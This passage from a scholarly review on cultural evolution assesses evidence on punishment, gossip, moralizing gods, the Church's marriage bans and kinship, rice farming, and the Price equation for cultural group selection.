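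The philosopher Francesco Guala made a different objection in 2012. He accepted that people punish others at a loss to themselves in experiments, but found little evidence that individuals in small societies do so to sustain cooperation. Ethnographers more often describe gossip, ridicule and ostracism, which demand little of the punisher, or punishment that the community has agreed on, which spreads the burden and the risk of revenge. The review *Punishment* (2019) notes that most studies reporting that punishment increases cooperation prevented its targets from retaliating. It also cites signs that researchers were more likely to publish positive results.

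The best field evidence for costly enforcement comes from the Turkana, nomadic herders in East Africa with no central government. In a 2011 study, Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd examined 88 Turkana raids on other groups. Several hundred warriors would risk their lives on a raid, though most were neither relatives nor close acquaintances. The community beat or fined men who deserted or hung back. *Institutionalised Commitment and Its Origins* (2026) treats this community punishment as a middle ground between private retaliation and a formal system of justice.

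The Turkana case shows that punishment can help sustain dangerous cooperation on a large scale without a state. It also supports Guala's point about the form punishment takes, because no warrior has to confront a deserter alone, whereas players in most public goods games must punish individually. The models of coordinated punishment therefore seem closer to real societies than the original experiments.

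### Gossip and ostracism

Gossip takes little effort and is often enjoyable, so it largely avoids the second-order problem. Avoiding a known cheat can even benefit the person who does it. In 2014, Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Michael Schultz had 216 people play public goods games in groups that changed each round. Some players could send a note about a previous partner to that person's next group, and some of the groups that received notes could also vote to exclude a member. People contributed more when others could gossip about them, and more still when gossip could lead to exclusion. Excluded players tended to contribute more when they returned.

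These players had little reason to lie. In real life, people may lie to hurt a rival or protect a friend, and their listeners often can't check the story. In a 2007 experiment by Ralf Sommerfeld and colleagues, gossip influenced whether people helped someone even when they could see for themselves how that person had behaved. A false story is especially dangerous when someone hears it from several acquaintances, because their accounts seem independent even if they all heard it from the same person. People also can't use gossip to punish an offence that nobody noticed, though belief in a watchful god might deter such offences.

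Gossip and ostracism can enforce bad norms as easily as punishment can. They also depend on how strongly people react when someone breaks a norm. *Anger and disgust shape judgments of social sanctions across cultures* (2024) reports that both emotions affect how appropriate people find confrontation, ostracism and gossip, especially in societies that value individual autonomy.

### Tight and loose societies

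The psychologist Michele Gelfand calls a society "tight" if it has many strong norms and little tolerance for people who break them, and "loose" if it has weaker norms and more tolerance. In a study published in 2011, she and her colleagues surveyed 6,823 people in 33 countries. Participants rated their agreement with six statements about their country, such as that it has many norms people are supposed to follow. Pakistan and Malaysia were among the tightest countries, and Ukraine and the Netherlands among the loosest. Gelfand argues that threats such as war, disease and scarcity make coordination more valuable, so threatened societies develop stricter norms.

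The scale is short and easy to use in many countries, but people have to judge their own country without a common standard. A person who has only lived under strict norms may not find them strict. A country might also be strict about sex and relaxed about tax, and a single score doesn't show that difference.

Eriksson and colleagues, including Gelfand, also measured tightness. In tighter countries, people were more accepting of physical confrontation (a correlation of 0.50) and ostracism (0.37). But tightness was almost unrelated to approval of angry remarks (−0.05) and at most weakly related to approval of gossip (−0.16). If tightness measured a general readiness to enforce norms, it should have predicted approval of all four.

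The same data offer mixed support for Gelfand's explanation. Approval of physical confrontation was higher in countries with a history of more infectious disease (a correlation of 0.47), but barely related to how threatened people felt (0.12). It was more strongly correlated with income (−0.67) and an index of gender equality (−0.72), with higher approval in poorer and less equal countries. Since poverty, disease and inequality tend to occur together, comparing countries at one point in time can't show which of them makes people stricter.

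## Do moralizing religions spread cooperation among strangers?

Gossip and punishment only work when somebody notices an offence and can find the offender. That is usually possible in a village, but a trader passing through a distant town may cheat and disappear. The psychologist Ara Norenzayan, Joseph Henrich and others have proposed that some religions helped solve this problem. People who believe that a god sees everything and punishes cheats have a reason to be honest with strangers, even when no human would catch them.

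Researchers use the terms "moralizing gods" and "Big Gods" for gods that punish people for how they treat each other, as well as for affronts to the gods themselves, such as a missed sacrifice or a broken taboo. Many gods punish only the affronts. Karma in Buddhism plays a role similar to a moralizing god's without involving a god, so some researchers study "broad supernatural punishment" instead.

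The hypothesis is that belief in a watchful god makes people fairer to strangers, and that such beliefs helped societies grow. The beliefs are said to have spread because groups that held them cooperated better, and then outgrew, conquered or converted their neighbours. Atkinson, Latham and Watts (2014), in *Are Big Gods a big deal in the emergence of big groups?*, argue that testing these claims requires several lines of evidence. For example, believers might share more in an experiment even if religion had nothing to do with the rise of empires.

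### Games with distant believers

In *Moralistic gods, supernatural punishment and the expansion of human sociality* (2016), Benjamin Purzycki and colleagues tested the claim about individuals by studying 591 people at eight field sites. *Moralizing gods, impartiality and religious parochialism across 15 societies* (Lang, Purzycki and colleagues, 2019) added participants and sites, bringing the total to 2,228 people. The participants included foragers, herders, farmers and wage labourers, and their religions ranged from Christianity, Hinduism and Buddhism to ancestor worship.

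The main test was the random allocation game. A player sits alone with 30 coins, two cups and a die with two colours. Coins in one cup go to an anonymous person of the same religion in a distant village. Coins in the other go to the player or, in a different round, to a fellow believer nearby. For each coin, the player mentally picks a cup and rolls the die. One colour means the coin goes into the chosen cup, and the other means it goes into the opposite cup.

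An honest player puts about 15 coins in each cup, whichever cup they favor. But nobody else knows which cup the player had in mind, so players can easily cheat without anyone being able to prove it. Even an honest player puts ten or fewer coins in the distant cup about one time in twenty, so researchers can detect cheating only from averages over many players.

At each site, the researchers chose a god who local people believed cared how they treated each other. Players then answered four yes-or-no questions about whether this god watches and punishes people. Compared with players who answered no to all four, those who answered yes to all four had 26% higher odds of giving each coin to the distant believer rather than keeping it. When the choice was between the distant believer and a local one, their odds of giving to the distant believer were 22% higher. For a player who splits the coins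 almost evenly, either increase means fewer than two extra coins out of 30 for the distant believer.

Some participants also played the dictator game, dividing ten coins as they liked. Belief in a watchful, punishing god was associated with giving the distant believer up to 1.25 more coins at the player's own expense and up to 0.89 more at a local believer's expense. All these estimates are imprecise, and the lowest plausible values are close to zero.

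The pattern is fairly specific. Giving to distant believers was not reliably related to how rewarding people thought the god was, how punishing they thought a less moralizing local god was, or what they thought of the police. But it is still a correlation, and people who already care about fairness may imagine a stricter god, or a strict upbringing may produce both the belief and the giving.

It is also unclear whether the god's moral concerns matter. *Gods are watching and so what?* (Bendixen, Lightner et al., 2023) reanalysed the data from these sites. Besides answering the yes-or-no questions, participants had listed what they thought angered the god, and the study calculated what share of each list concerned harm or benefit to other people. In the preregistered analysis, participants with a larger share of these items did not reliably give more to distant believers. One possible reason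 is that participants took the gods' interest in how people behave for granted, since the researchers had chosen gods known for it. If that is not the reason, the result suggests that a watchful god might encourage people to follow whatever rules apply, moral or not.

The evidence on religious outsiders is more mixed. Belief in a punishing god had no reliable effect on how honestly people played when the other cup belonged to someone of a different religion. In the dictator game, it was associated with giving outsiders up to 1.23 more coins, but this result was clear only after adjusting for how close people felt to the other group. When players had to choose between a distant believer and an outsider, belief in a punishing god tended to favour outsiders at Christian sites and fellow believers elsewhere. The researchers also avoided outside groups in direct conflict with the players. The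 games therefore offer some support for the idea that belief in such gods widens cooperation among fellow believers, but little reason to expect that cooperation to extend to everyone.

### Do reminders of God make people more generous?

Experiments can test whether thinking about religion affects how people treat strangers by reminding some participants of religion and not others, a technique called priming. In a 2007 experiment by Azim Shariff and Norenzayan, participants unscrambled sentences containing words like "divine" and "God", then divided ten dollars between themselves and a stranger. They gave away more than twice as much as people who had not seen religious words. Norenzayan and Shariff reviewed such work in *The origin and evolution of religious prosociality* (2008) and concluded that religious thoughts reduce cheating and increase generosity between anonymous strangers.

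Later evidence was less encouraging. In 2015, Cristina Gomes and Michael McCullough published a larger, preregistered replication of the sentence experiment and found no effect. A meta-analysis by Shariff and colleagues found that priming worked on religious people but not reliably on others, as one would expect if the effect comes from belief. But Michiel van Elk and colleagues showed that the overall effect could disappear, depending on how one corrects for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

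The review *Religion and Morality* calls the priming evidence tentative and adds that the same word can evoke different ideas of God. People who feel close to a loving God are less likely to support the death penalty, while those who imagine a powerful judge are more likely to. A reminder of God might therefore have opposite effects on two believers.

Lang and colleagues used more concrete reminders, such as playing the game inside a temple or beside religious images. Participants gave distant believers no more after a reminder of the moralizing god than without one, although they gave somewhat less after a reminder of a local god. Lang and colleagues point out that most believers already split the coins about evenly without a reminder, which left little room for improvement. This explanation is plausible, but it means the field experiments do little to show that belief causes fairness. Outside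 this project, Bendixen and colleagues cite a study in which the Ik of Uganda gave more to a needy member of their community after a reminder of supernatural punishment.

### Which came first, moralizing gods or large societies?

*Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history* (Whitehouse, François and colleagues, 2019), published in *Nature*, looked like a decisive test of the historical claim. The researchers used Seshat, a databank on past societies, and coded 414 societies from 30 regions over 10,000 years. They combined 51 measures of population, territory, hierarchy and other features into a single social complexity score between 0 and 1. Twelve regions had scores from both before and after the first evidence of moralizing gods.

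In those regions, complexity rose more than five times as fast before moralizing gods appeared as it did afterwards. In ten of the twelve, the gods appeared within a century of the society passing a complexity score of 0.6, or about a million people. Whitehouse and colleagues concluded that moralizing gods were not needed to build large societies, though they might have helped hold diverse empires together. The researchers also suggested that worshipping in the same way mattered more at first than worshipping a particular kind of god, because standardized rituals appeared on average 1,100 years before the gods.

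The conclusion depended on what people believed before the first evidence of moralizing gods, and the databank contained almost no information about that. Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods*, found that 490 of the 801 observations in the analysis (61%) had the value "unknown" or "suspected unknown". The original team had treated all 490 as societies without moralizing gods, without reporting it.

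Reconstructions based on Polynesian ethnography suggest that Hawaiians believed in spirits who punished wrongdoing well before Europeans arrived, but the databank dates their moralizing gods only from when Europeans wrote those beliefs down. Small and early societies rarely left written records, so treating missing records as evidence that a society had no moralizing gods makes such gods appear late almost everywhere.

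The timing was also fragile because in six of the twelve regions, moralizing gods first appear in the record when conquerors or missionaries arrive. The databank gave conquered regions the population of the whole conquering empire, so three of them jumped from a few thousand people to around 20 million within a century. The original analysis counted that jump as growth before the gods appeared. When Beheim and colleagues dated the gods' first appearance a century earlier, the main result reversed. When they instead left out the six regions, the growth rates before and after the gods appeared no longer clearly differed.

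Beheim and colleagues also removed the unknown values and estimated that moralizing gods had probably emerged about 960 years before they were first recorded. This estimate deserves as much caution as the original result. Only one of the twelve regions had a known absence of moralizing gods before their first appearance, and a statistical model fitted to data with almost no known absences will tend to estimate that such gods were likely anywhere. The critique therefore did not show that moralizing gods came early, although it removed the evidence that they came late.

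The original team retracted the paper in 2021 and later published a corrected and extended version, *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data* (2023). With more data, a new treatment of missing values and a more direct test of causation, Whitehouse and colleagues again found that the largest increases in complexity came before moralizing gods. Replying to commentators in *Big Gods and big science* (2022), Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues attribute the rise of both mainly to intense warfare and productive agriculture. On their account, large societies tend to have moralizing gods because the same conditions favoured both, even though neither caused the other.

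The new version addresses the complaint about undisclosed coding, but no statistical method can recover beliefs that nobody recorded. According to Bendixen and colleagues, recent interviews and surveys of ethnographic writing both indicate that belief in supernatural punishment for moral offences is common in small societies too. If so, the databank's dates may partly reflect when people began to write about their gods. This would also be a problem for the moralizing gods hypothesis, because a belief that many small societies share can't by itself explain why a few of them became very large.

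### Galton's problem

Even with perfect records, researchers would have to decide how many independent cases they had. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, after Francis Galton. When the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented correlations between customs across hundreds of societies in 1889, Galton asked how many of those societies had acquired their customs independently.

Suppose that eight societies have both punishing gods and powerful chiefs, and eight others have neither. If the sixteen cases were independent, a match this perfect would arise by chance about once in 6,400 times. But perhaps the first eight descend from one ancestral society that happened to have both, and the other eight from an ancestor that had neither. Then there are only two independent cases, and the match is very weak evidence that the two traits are linked. Societies can also resemble each other because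 they borrowed from the same neighbour.

Phylogenetic methods, which biologists developed to compare species, account for common descent by counting a trait that eight societies inherited from a single ancestor as one gain instead of eight. Researchers first build a family tree of societies, usually from similarities in their languages. They then record which of today's societies have each trait and estimate how often the traits appeared and disappeared along the branches. In one model, societies gain and lose gods and chiefs independently. In another, having one changes the chance of gaining or losing the other. If the second model fits better, the estimated rates also indicate which trait usually came first.

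Joseph Watts and colleagues applied this method to 96 Austronesian societies in 2015. These societies suit it well because they descend from seafarers who settled islands from Madagascar to Easter Island, and the family tree of their languages is well studied. Broad supernatural punishment tended to come before political complexity, whereas belief in a moralizing high god, who created or rules the cosmos, tended to come after it. This supports a modified version of the historical claim, in which ancestors and local spirits played the role that Norenzayan and Henrich mostly attribute to Big Gods.

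The method still relies on inferences about what ancestral societies believed, and it handles beliefs borrowed from other societies less well than inherited ones. Austronesian chiefdoms were also far smaller than the empires in the Seshat dispute, and Whitehouse and colleagues regard the region as an exception. A religion can also support social complexity without supporting fairness. In 2016, Watts's group found that human sacrifice had helped maintain Austronesian class systems and make them hereditary.

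### Displays, converts and children

To spread, a religion first has to convince people. *The Evolution of Prosocial Religions* (Slingerland, Henrich and Norenzayan, 2013) proposes five mechanisms by which competition between groups could have favoured prosocial religions. One involves extravagant displays, which Henrich calls credibility-enhancing displays. These are actions that a person would be unlikely to take unless they sincerely held the belief they profess, and they might include long fasts, celibacy or giving away one's property. People who learn from others have reason to look for such actions because anyone can claim to believe in a god.

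An example with invented numbers shows how much more an action can reveal than words. Suppose a listener thinks a preacher is as likely to be a fraud as a sincere believer. Nearly all sincere preachers (95%) praise God, but so do 90% of frauds, so hearing this praise raises the listener's confidence that the preacher is sincere only from 50% to 51%. If 60% of sincere preachers would fast for a month but only 10% of frauds would, seeing the fast raises that confidence from 50% to 86%. The listener has still learned only that the preacher is probably sincere, which doesn't make the preacher's beliefs true.

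The anthropologist Richard Sosis has studied sacrifice in a different role, as proof of commitment to a group. A person who only wants to share in the benefits is unlikely to join a group that demands a great deal. In 2003, Sosis and Eric Bressler published data on 83 communes in the nineteenth-century United States that had asked members to give up things like alcohol, meat, jewellery or contact with outsiders. Communes that demanded more lasted longer if they were religious, but not if they were secular.

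This is good evidence that sacrifice and religion work together in some way. It doesn't show whether the sacrifices kept out free riders, strengthened members' faith, or reflected how devoted members already were when they joined. The comparison was between religious and secular groups, so it also doesn't isolate the effect of moralizing gods.

Conversion can spread a religion much faster than births alone. The sociologist Rodney Stark estimated that Christianity grew by about 40% a decade, from perhaps 1,000 people in AD 40 to almost 34 million by 350. The starting figure is a guess, but the calculation shows that Christianity could have transformed the Roman Empire without sudden mass conversions, if believers kept winning over friends and relatives at a steady rate.

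High fertility spreads a religion more slowly, but the growth compounds. If a religious group grows by half each generation while the rest of the population stays the same size, it will be about 58 times its original size after ten generations. If a fifth of each generation leaves, it will be only about six times its original size, so growth depends heavily on keeping children in the faith. The Amish win few converts but have grown quickly through large families. The Shakers, who required celibacy, relied entirely on recruiting outsiders and almost died out.

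In six Seshat regions, moralizing gods first appear with conquerors or missionaries, which is further evidence that these beliefs often spread with successful groups. But a conquering army may win because of its horses or steel. Religions also carry other rules, such as the medieval Church's limits on marriage between relatives, so a religion can succeed for reasons unrelated to its god.

### Gods as a way to police other people

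A rival account starts from what individuals gain by promoting these beliefs. In *Prosocial religions as folk-technologies of mutual policing*, Fitouchi, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue that people want to control how much others cooperate. A villager who worries that his neighbours will steal has a reason to persuade them that a god punishes theft. He might also gain a reputation for protecting the community, or exploit the belief by telling them that the god demands gifts for his own family.

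Fitouchi and colleagues propose that people endorse supernatural punishment for as long as they think it is necessary to make others cooperate. It matters little to this account whether the threat actually makes people cooperate. They use the account to explain why moralizing religions have declined in modern societies, presumably because people now rely on police and courts. It also covers religions that mainly extract benefits from the weak, and religions that make believing in the god a moral duty. It treats all of these as cultural attractors that arise from different incentives.

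The mutual-policing account fits the weak and inconsistent effects of belief on behaviour better than its rival does. It also predicts moralizing gods in small societies, since people there have neighbours to control too. Nicolas Baumard, one of its proponents, had earlier linked moralizing religion to growing affluence in the first millennium BC. But Egyptians already believed in supernatural enforcement of *maat*, or right order, by about 2800 BC, and this early date is easier to explain by a desire to control one's neighbours than by affluence.

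Defenders of the moralizing gods hypothesis can reply that the account explains why people preach such beliefs better than why listeners accept them. A villager has good reason to doubt a threat that clearly benefits the neighbour who makes it. Credibility-enhancing displays could explain why he is persuaded, and people who fast in private or die for their faith seem to be motivated by more than a wish to control others' behaviour. That wish also exists in every village, so it does not explain why most believers today follow a handful of religions.

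The moralizing gods and mutual-policing accounts are partly compatible, since people could invent watchful gods to control their neighbours and some versions could then spread because they helped groups to cooperate. But the moralizing gods hypothesis fails if belief in divine punishment doesn't make people treat each other better, whereas the mutual-policing account requires only that people think it does. Researchers could test the mutual-policing account by measuring how much people expect others to cheat and whether their belief in a punishing god rises and falls with that expectation, even where the belief has no effect on anyone's honesty.

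## Do family systems and other institutions shape how people think?

Joseph Henrich and others argue that the medieval Church's limits on marriage between relatives changed European families and, through them, how Europeans think. They were trying to explain why the people psychologists typically study are unusual.

### WEIRD samples

In 2010, Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan pointed out that psychologists had based most of their claims about people in general on Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. One of their examples, described in Harvard Magazine's *Can the Catholic Church Help Explain Western Psychology?* (2019), is that caution about losing money might be a recent development in industrialized places rather than part of human nature.

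A finding from a WEIRD sample may hold everywhere, but researchers have to test it in other populations to find out. In the 15-population study of punishment, for example, the general pattern was the same everywhere, but its strength varied enormously. Some large replication projects have found little difference between countries in classic psychological effects. Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues (2024), in *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity*, argue that the projects' methods may explain this.

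### Measuring kinship intensity

Kinship intensity is the degree to which family ties organize people's lives. Where it is high, a man might marry his uncle's daughter, live with his brothers and their wives, and depend on his clan for land and loans. A man in a society with low kinship intensity lives with his wife and children and borrows from a bank.

Schulz, Bahrami-Rad and colleagues (2019), in *The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation*, measured it with an index based on the Ethnographic Atlas, which codes anthropologists' and historians' descriptions of 1,291 populations before industrialization. The index averages five features:

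- a preference for marrying cousins
- men having several wives
- several generations of married relatives living together
- tracing descent mainly through one parent's side
- clans that live in one place, or communities whose members marry each other

Two societies can get the same score for different reasons, so the team also used twentieth-century rates of cousin marriage. They estimated the rates for Italy, Spain and France from requests for the pope's permission to marry a cousin.

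A high score isn't a defect, because close families also provide a financial safety net. Jonathan Beauchamp, one of the researchers, stresses this trade-off in *Mapping the end of incest and dawn of individualism* (2019).

### The Church hypothesis

According to Schulz and colleagues, farming favoured intensive kinship because large family groups could defend land and organize work. People who grow up in such groups learn to obey elders, conform and put relatives first, and have less reason to trust strangers.

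The Western Church, the branch of Christianity that became Roman Catholicism, then broke up these groups. It banned marriage with more and more relatives, including sixth cousins and in-laws by early in the second millennium. If every couple has two surviving children and relatives never marry each other, a person has 4 first cousins and 4,096 sixth cousins, so the ban could rule out everybody in a village. The Church also opposed arranged marriage and often required newly married couples to set up their own household. It ended legal adoption and concubinage, so many family lines died out without a legitimate heir. By 1500, much of Europe lived in small, fairly independent households.

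Henrich thinks the Church stumbled on its combination of rules without foreseeing their effects. Harvard Magazine reports that medieval Europeans blamed disasters such as plague on God's anger at incest.

### Countries, regions and immigrants' children

Schulz and colleagues collected 24 measures of individualism, conformity, and fairness and trust towards strangers. The measures included surveys, blood donations, a dice game in which students could lie for money, and the parking tickets that United Nations diplomats in New York left unpaid while they had immunity.

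Across countries, the number of centuries a population's ancestors had spent under the Western Church before 1500 correlated at 0.63 with a scale combining 17 of the measures. An extra 500 years went with a 91% lower rate of cousin marriage and a difference of 0.80 to 1.15 standard deviations in four of the measures. In 16 countries with data from Asch's line experiment, people went along with the group more where kinship was more intensive (a correlation of 0.72). As the theory predicts, the relationships were much weaker for the Eastern Church, which never adopted such broad bans on cousin marriage.

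But countries with a long history under the Western Church also tend to be rich and well governed, which could itself make people trusting. Adjusting for income can't settle the matter, because trust may have helped make these countries rich.

Comparing regions within the same European country holds national wealth and law constant. A place counted as exposed to the Church in any half-century between 550 and 1500 if it had a bishopric within 100 kilometres. Across 440 regions and more than 200,000 survey respondents, another thousand years of exposure was associated with roughly a tenth of a standard deviation more individualism, trust and belief in others' fairness, and somewhat less conformity.

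Schulz and colleagues call these effects large, given that all of Europe was Christian by 1500, but they are small for individuals. If we pick one person from each of two regions whose exposure to the Church differs by a thousand years, the person from the region with longer exposure will be more trusting about 53% of the time. The effects look smaller than the country-level ones partly because they are measured against differences between individuals, which are much larger than differences between national averages.

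The differences within Italy are more striking. In the provinces with the most cousin marriage, under 30% of households used cheques, compared with over 60% in provinces with almost none. A doubling of the rate of cousin marriage was associated with about 8 fewer bags of donated blood per 1,000 people, against an average of 28. The blood donation result held after adjusting for the borders of the old southern kingdoms, so it doesn't just reflect a difference between north and south.

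The third analysis covered about 14,000 adults born in Europe to immigrant mothers. They grew up under the same national laws and institutions, so differences linked to their mothers' countries must have come from their families or communities. An additional thousand years of Western Church exposure in the mother's country was associated with a difference of 0.16 to 0.29 standard deviations. Kinship intensity also predicted conformity and individualism among people whose families came from the same country but belonged to different ethnic groups, which makes national wealth a less likely explanation.

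This is the best of the three designs for showing that psychological differences can pass down through families. It is weaker evidence about the Church, because exposure to the Eastern Church predicted individualism and lower conformity in this group even more strongly than exposure to the Western Church did, which we wouldn't expect from the theory. The results also can't rule out some genetic inheritance, though Schulz and colleagues think the differences are mainly cultural because they are linked to fairly recent events, even between regions of one country.

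### Did the Church change the family?

The hypothesis requires that European families were close-knit before the bans. Schulz told the Harvard Gazette (2019) that good evidence shows they resembled families elsewhere. Le Bris and Gay (2023) disagree in *Distance to innovations, kinship intensity, and psychological traits*. They cite funeral inscriptions and inheritance law as evidence that Roman families were already nuclear. They also cite Saint Augustine's testimony that people looked down on cousin marriage by the fifth century.

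Research on early medieval Germany suggests the same. *Demography and life histories across the Roman frontier in Germany 400–700 ce* reports 68 probable couples with no sign of other partners, and only five people who had children with more than one partner. It concludes that Christianity reinforced an existing avoidance of marriage between close relatives. However, monogamy is only one part of kinship intensity, and Christianity had already influenced this region.

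Passmore and Watts, in *WEIRD People and The Western Church*, emphasize that little is known about ordinary families of the time because Roman records mostly describe rich men. They suggest that Church leaders may have put into law a change that was already under way. The earliest rule in Henrich's list, from 305, only barred a widower from marrying his wife's sister, and a ban on marrying third cousins didn't come until 874. A written ban also doesn't show that villagers obeyed it. The country-level measure of exposure to the Church counts only years in which rulers enforced its marriage policies. If rulers were more willing to enforce them where kinship was already loose, exposure would predict loose kinship even if the Church had changed nothing.

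Passmore and Watts also addressed Galton's problem, that related societies are not independent cases. They repeated the country analysis using a family tree of languages to represent shared ancestry. The estimated effect on kinship intensity of an extra century under the Western Church shrank from 0.23 standard deviations to 0.06, with a plausible range of 0.01 to 0.10. Schulz and colleagues had partly allowed for the problem, mainly by recalculating their margins of error, which doesn't change the estimate itself. The true effect could be larger than 0.06 if the Church spread along the same lines as languages, because the adjustment would then remove part of the Church's influence. The tree was also rough and gave each country only one language.

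le Bris and Gay tested a rival explanation. They suppose that the nuclear family is the original human form and that more complex families spread outwards from early farming centres such as the Fertile Crescent and central China. Western Europe, on this view, kept its small families because it was far away. When they analysed the same data with both explanations together, distance from these centres predicted kinship intensity and Church exposure no longer clearly did. For psychology, the results were mixed. Church exposure predicted six of ten country-level measures and distance predicted four. The Church did better among Europeans and distance did better among immigrants' children.

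The link between intensive kinship and distrust of strangers therefore has more support than the claim that the Church loosened European kinship. If le Bris and Gay are right, the Church may have affected Europeans' psychology in some way other than through the family. Distance from early farming centres could equally be a proxy for something else, such as how long a region has had states.

### Rice, wheat and a kingdom

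Giving similar people different institutions would provide better evidence about cause. Paddy rice needs shared irrigation and about twice as much labour as wheat, so rice farmers depend more on their neighbours. The psychologist Thomas Talhelm proposed that this makes rice-growing societies more collectivistic. In a 2014 study of 1,162 Chinese students, he and his colleagues found that those from the rice-growing south were more interdependent than those from the wheat-growing north. But the two regions differ in many other ways, and Hu and Yuan (2015), in *Large-scale psychological differences within China explained by rice vs. wheat agriculture*, questioned how the study had grouped other crops.

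In *People quasi-randomly assigned to farm rice are more collectivistic*, Talhelm and Dong (2024) make a closer comparison between two state farms that the Chinese government set up 56 kilometres apart in the 1950s. One grows rice. The other grows wheat because most of its land is too far above the Yellow River to irrigate economically. Officials sent veterans, urban youths and others to the farms, apparently without regard to their experience or preferences. Only one of the 234 farmers in the study was born in a mainly rice-growing province.

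The farmers drew circles for themselves and their relatives, spent money to reward or punish an imaginary friend or stranger in a business deal, and chose whether a rabbit belongs with a carrot or with another animal. Rice farmers drew their own circles smaller in proportion to their relatives' circles. They favoured friends over strangers more, largely because they punished a dishonest stranger more harshly. They also picked the carrot more often, which psychologists take as a sign of thinking in terms of relationships rather than categories. The difference in circle size was about two thirds as large as the gap earlier studies had found between Western and Asian samples, and the difference in favouring friends was about half as large.

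To save water, the rice farm moves about a third of its farmers to other crops each year. Whether a farmer had grown rice that year made no detectable difference to the results, so the habits seem to be shared across the community rather than dependent on recent work in the paddies.

An important weakness of the study is that it compares only two farms. Random assignment makes the people similar, but any other difference between the farms, such as how their managers treated workers, could produce the same results. The farmers were also volunteers, Talhelm and Dong didn't preregister the study, and the difference in thinking style appeared only after they adjusted for characteristics such as age.

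Lowes, Nunn and colleagues (2017) studied how a state affects rule-following in *The Evolution of Culture and Institutions*. The Kuba Kingdom arose in Central Africa in the early seventeenth century and had courts with juries, police, taxes and an unwritten constitution, while its neighbours lived in independent villages and chieftaincies. People from the kingdom followed rules less and cheated more for money than people from just outside it, although centuries of law might be expected to have the opposite effect.

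Lowes and colleagues suggest that parents put less effort into teaching honesty when courts and police already punish cheats. Kuba parents did think it less important to teach children to follow rules. Outside enforcement would then be replacing the inner motive, which is the reverse of internalization. Comparing neighbours removes many differences in climate and history, but the kingdom's borders were not random, and its people may have learned to evade rules because they resented taxes or officials. The result also fits poorly with the public goods experiments in 16 cities, where students from countries with a stronger rule of law did less antisocial punishing. Strong states may lead people to treat strangers well in some circumstances and to rely on the police to enforce honesty in others.

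### How a value can outlast its cause

The economist Ester Boserup suggested in 1970 that the plough had affected ideas about women. Women did much of the farming in societies that used hoes. Ploughing takes more strength than hoeing and is hard to combine with looking after small children, so men took over the fields and women worked more at home. People may then have come to see this division of labour as right and not just convenient.

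In 2013, Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn found that descendants of societies that used the plough hold less egalitarian views about gender today, and that fewer of the women work outside the home. The difference in beliefs also appeared among immigrants' children born and raised in the same country, most of whom had probably never used a plough.

The belief can survive because parents teach it as a view about men and women, without mentioning farming, so nothing prompts their children to drop it when tractors arrive. The belief also creates conditions that seem to confirm it. If few women have paid jobs, girls see few examples to copy, and employers and schools plan around mothers who stay at home. Giuliano and Nunn later found that people care less about tradition if their ancestors' climate varied more from one generation to the next. This fits the models in which copying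 the previous generation helps only while the environment stays much the same.

*The shadow of the family* lists studies that link trust today to self-governing cities in medieval Italy and to the West African slave trade. Galton's problem affects such findings too. In 2019, the economist Morgan Kelly examined 27 studies that linked modern outcomes to historical causes, and replaced the proposed cause in each with random numbers that were similar in nearby places. In most cases, the random numbers explained the outcome at least as well. Studying immigrants' children doesn't avoid this problem, because their parents' countries are neighbours too.

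## Does competition between groups select norms?

If punishment can keep almost any norm in place, it is puzzling that so many norms seem to help the groups that hold them. One proposed explanation is cultural group selection, in which norms spread because the groups that hold them outlast or outgrow other groups, or because outsiders join or imitate those groups. Darwin similarly argued in *The Descent of Man* that a tribe whose members were always ready to help each other would defeat most other tribes.

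### How a norm can lose in every group and still spread

Helping a group often means giving something up, so helpers may do worse than their neighbours even while their group does better than others. The Price equation, named after the geneticist George Price, separates these two effects. Suppose that everyone in the next generation learns their customs from one person in this one, and call the people who learn from someone that person's successors. Then:

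*W̄* Δ*p* = Cov(*W*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ) + E(*W*ᵢ Δ*p*ᵢ)

- *p* is the share of the whole population that follows the norm, and Δ*p* is its change over one generation.
- *p*ᵢ is the share that follows it in group *i*, and Δ*p*ᵢ is the change in that share.
- *W*ᵢ is the average number of successors per member of group *i*, and *W̄* is the average for everyone.
- Cov, the covariance, is positive if groups where more people follow the norm also leave more successors per member. This is the between-group part.
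- E is an average over the groups, weighted by their size. This is the within-group part, and it is negative if followers of the norm do worse than their neighbours.

In an example with invented numbers, two villages of 100 people have a norm of helping to repair the flood wall. Each villager leaves 1 successor, plus 0.5 times the share of the village that helps, minus 0.1 if the villager helps.

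| | Upper village | Lower village | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpers before | 80 of 100 (80%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Successors per helper | 1.3 | 1.0 | – |
| Successors per non-helper | 1.4 | 1.1 | – |
| Helpers after | 104 of 132 (78.8%) | 20 of 108 (18.5%) | 124 of 240 (51.7%) |

Helping becomes less common in both villages but more common overall, because the village with more helpers grows faster. In the equation, the between-group part is 0.036 and the within-group part is −0.016. Dividing their sum, 0.020, by the average of 1.2 successors gives the overall rise of 1.7 percentage points.

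If the same rules continue, the overall share of helpers peaks at about 59% after eight generations and then falls, because by then most people live in the upper village, where helping is still becoming less common. Competition between groups can keep favouring such a norm only if something keeps the groups different.

### Why culture gives group selection more scope than genes

Researchers measure how different groups are with a statistic called *F*ₛₜ, the share of all the variation in a trait that lies between groups. It is 0 if the groups are identical and 1 if everyone agrees within each group but the groups have nothing in common. In the two villages, it is 0.36. For a norm like theirs, the between-group part outweighs the within-group part if:

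*b*/*c* > 1/*F*ₛₜ

Here *b* is the total benefit one helper brings to the village (0.5) and *c* is what she gives up (0.1). The ratio *b*/*c* is 5, above the required 2.8.

Migration makes this condition much harder to meet. If a tenth of each village moved to the other every generation and nothing else changed, *F*ₛₜ would fall to about 0.04 within five generations, and the benefit would have to be about 26 times the cost. This is why most biologists think selection between large groups has little effect on genes, which migrants pass on to their children regardless of what the locals think.

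Migrants can, however, take up local customs, both because they tend to conform to what is common and because sanctions give them a reason to. Sanctions can also change which behavior spreads within a group. If non-helpers in the upper village lost more than 0.1 successors through fines or ostracism, helping would spread there instead of declining, and selection within the village would no longer work against group selection. The lower village might have too few helpers to impose any fines, so the two villages would stay different.

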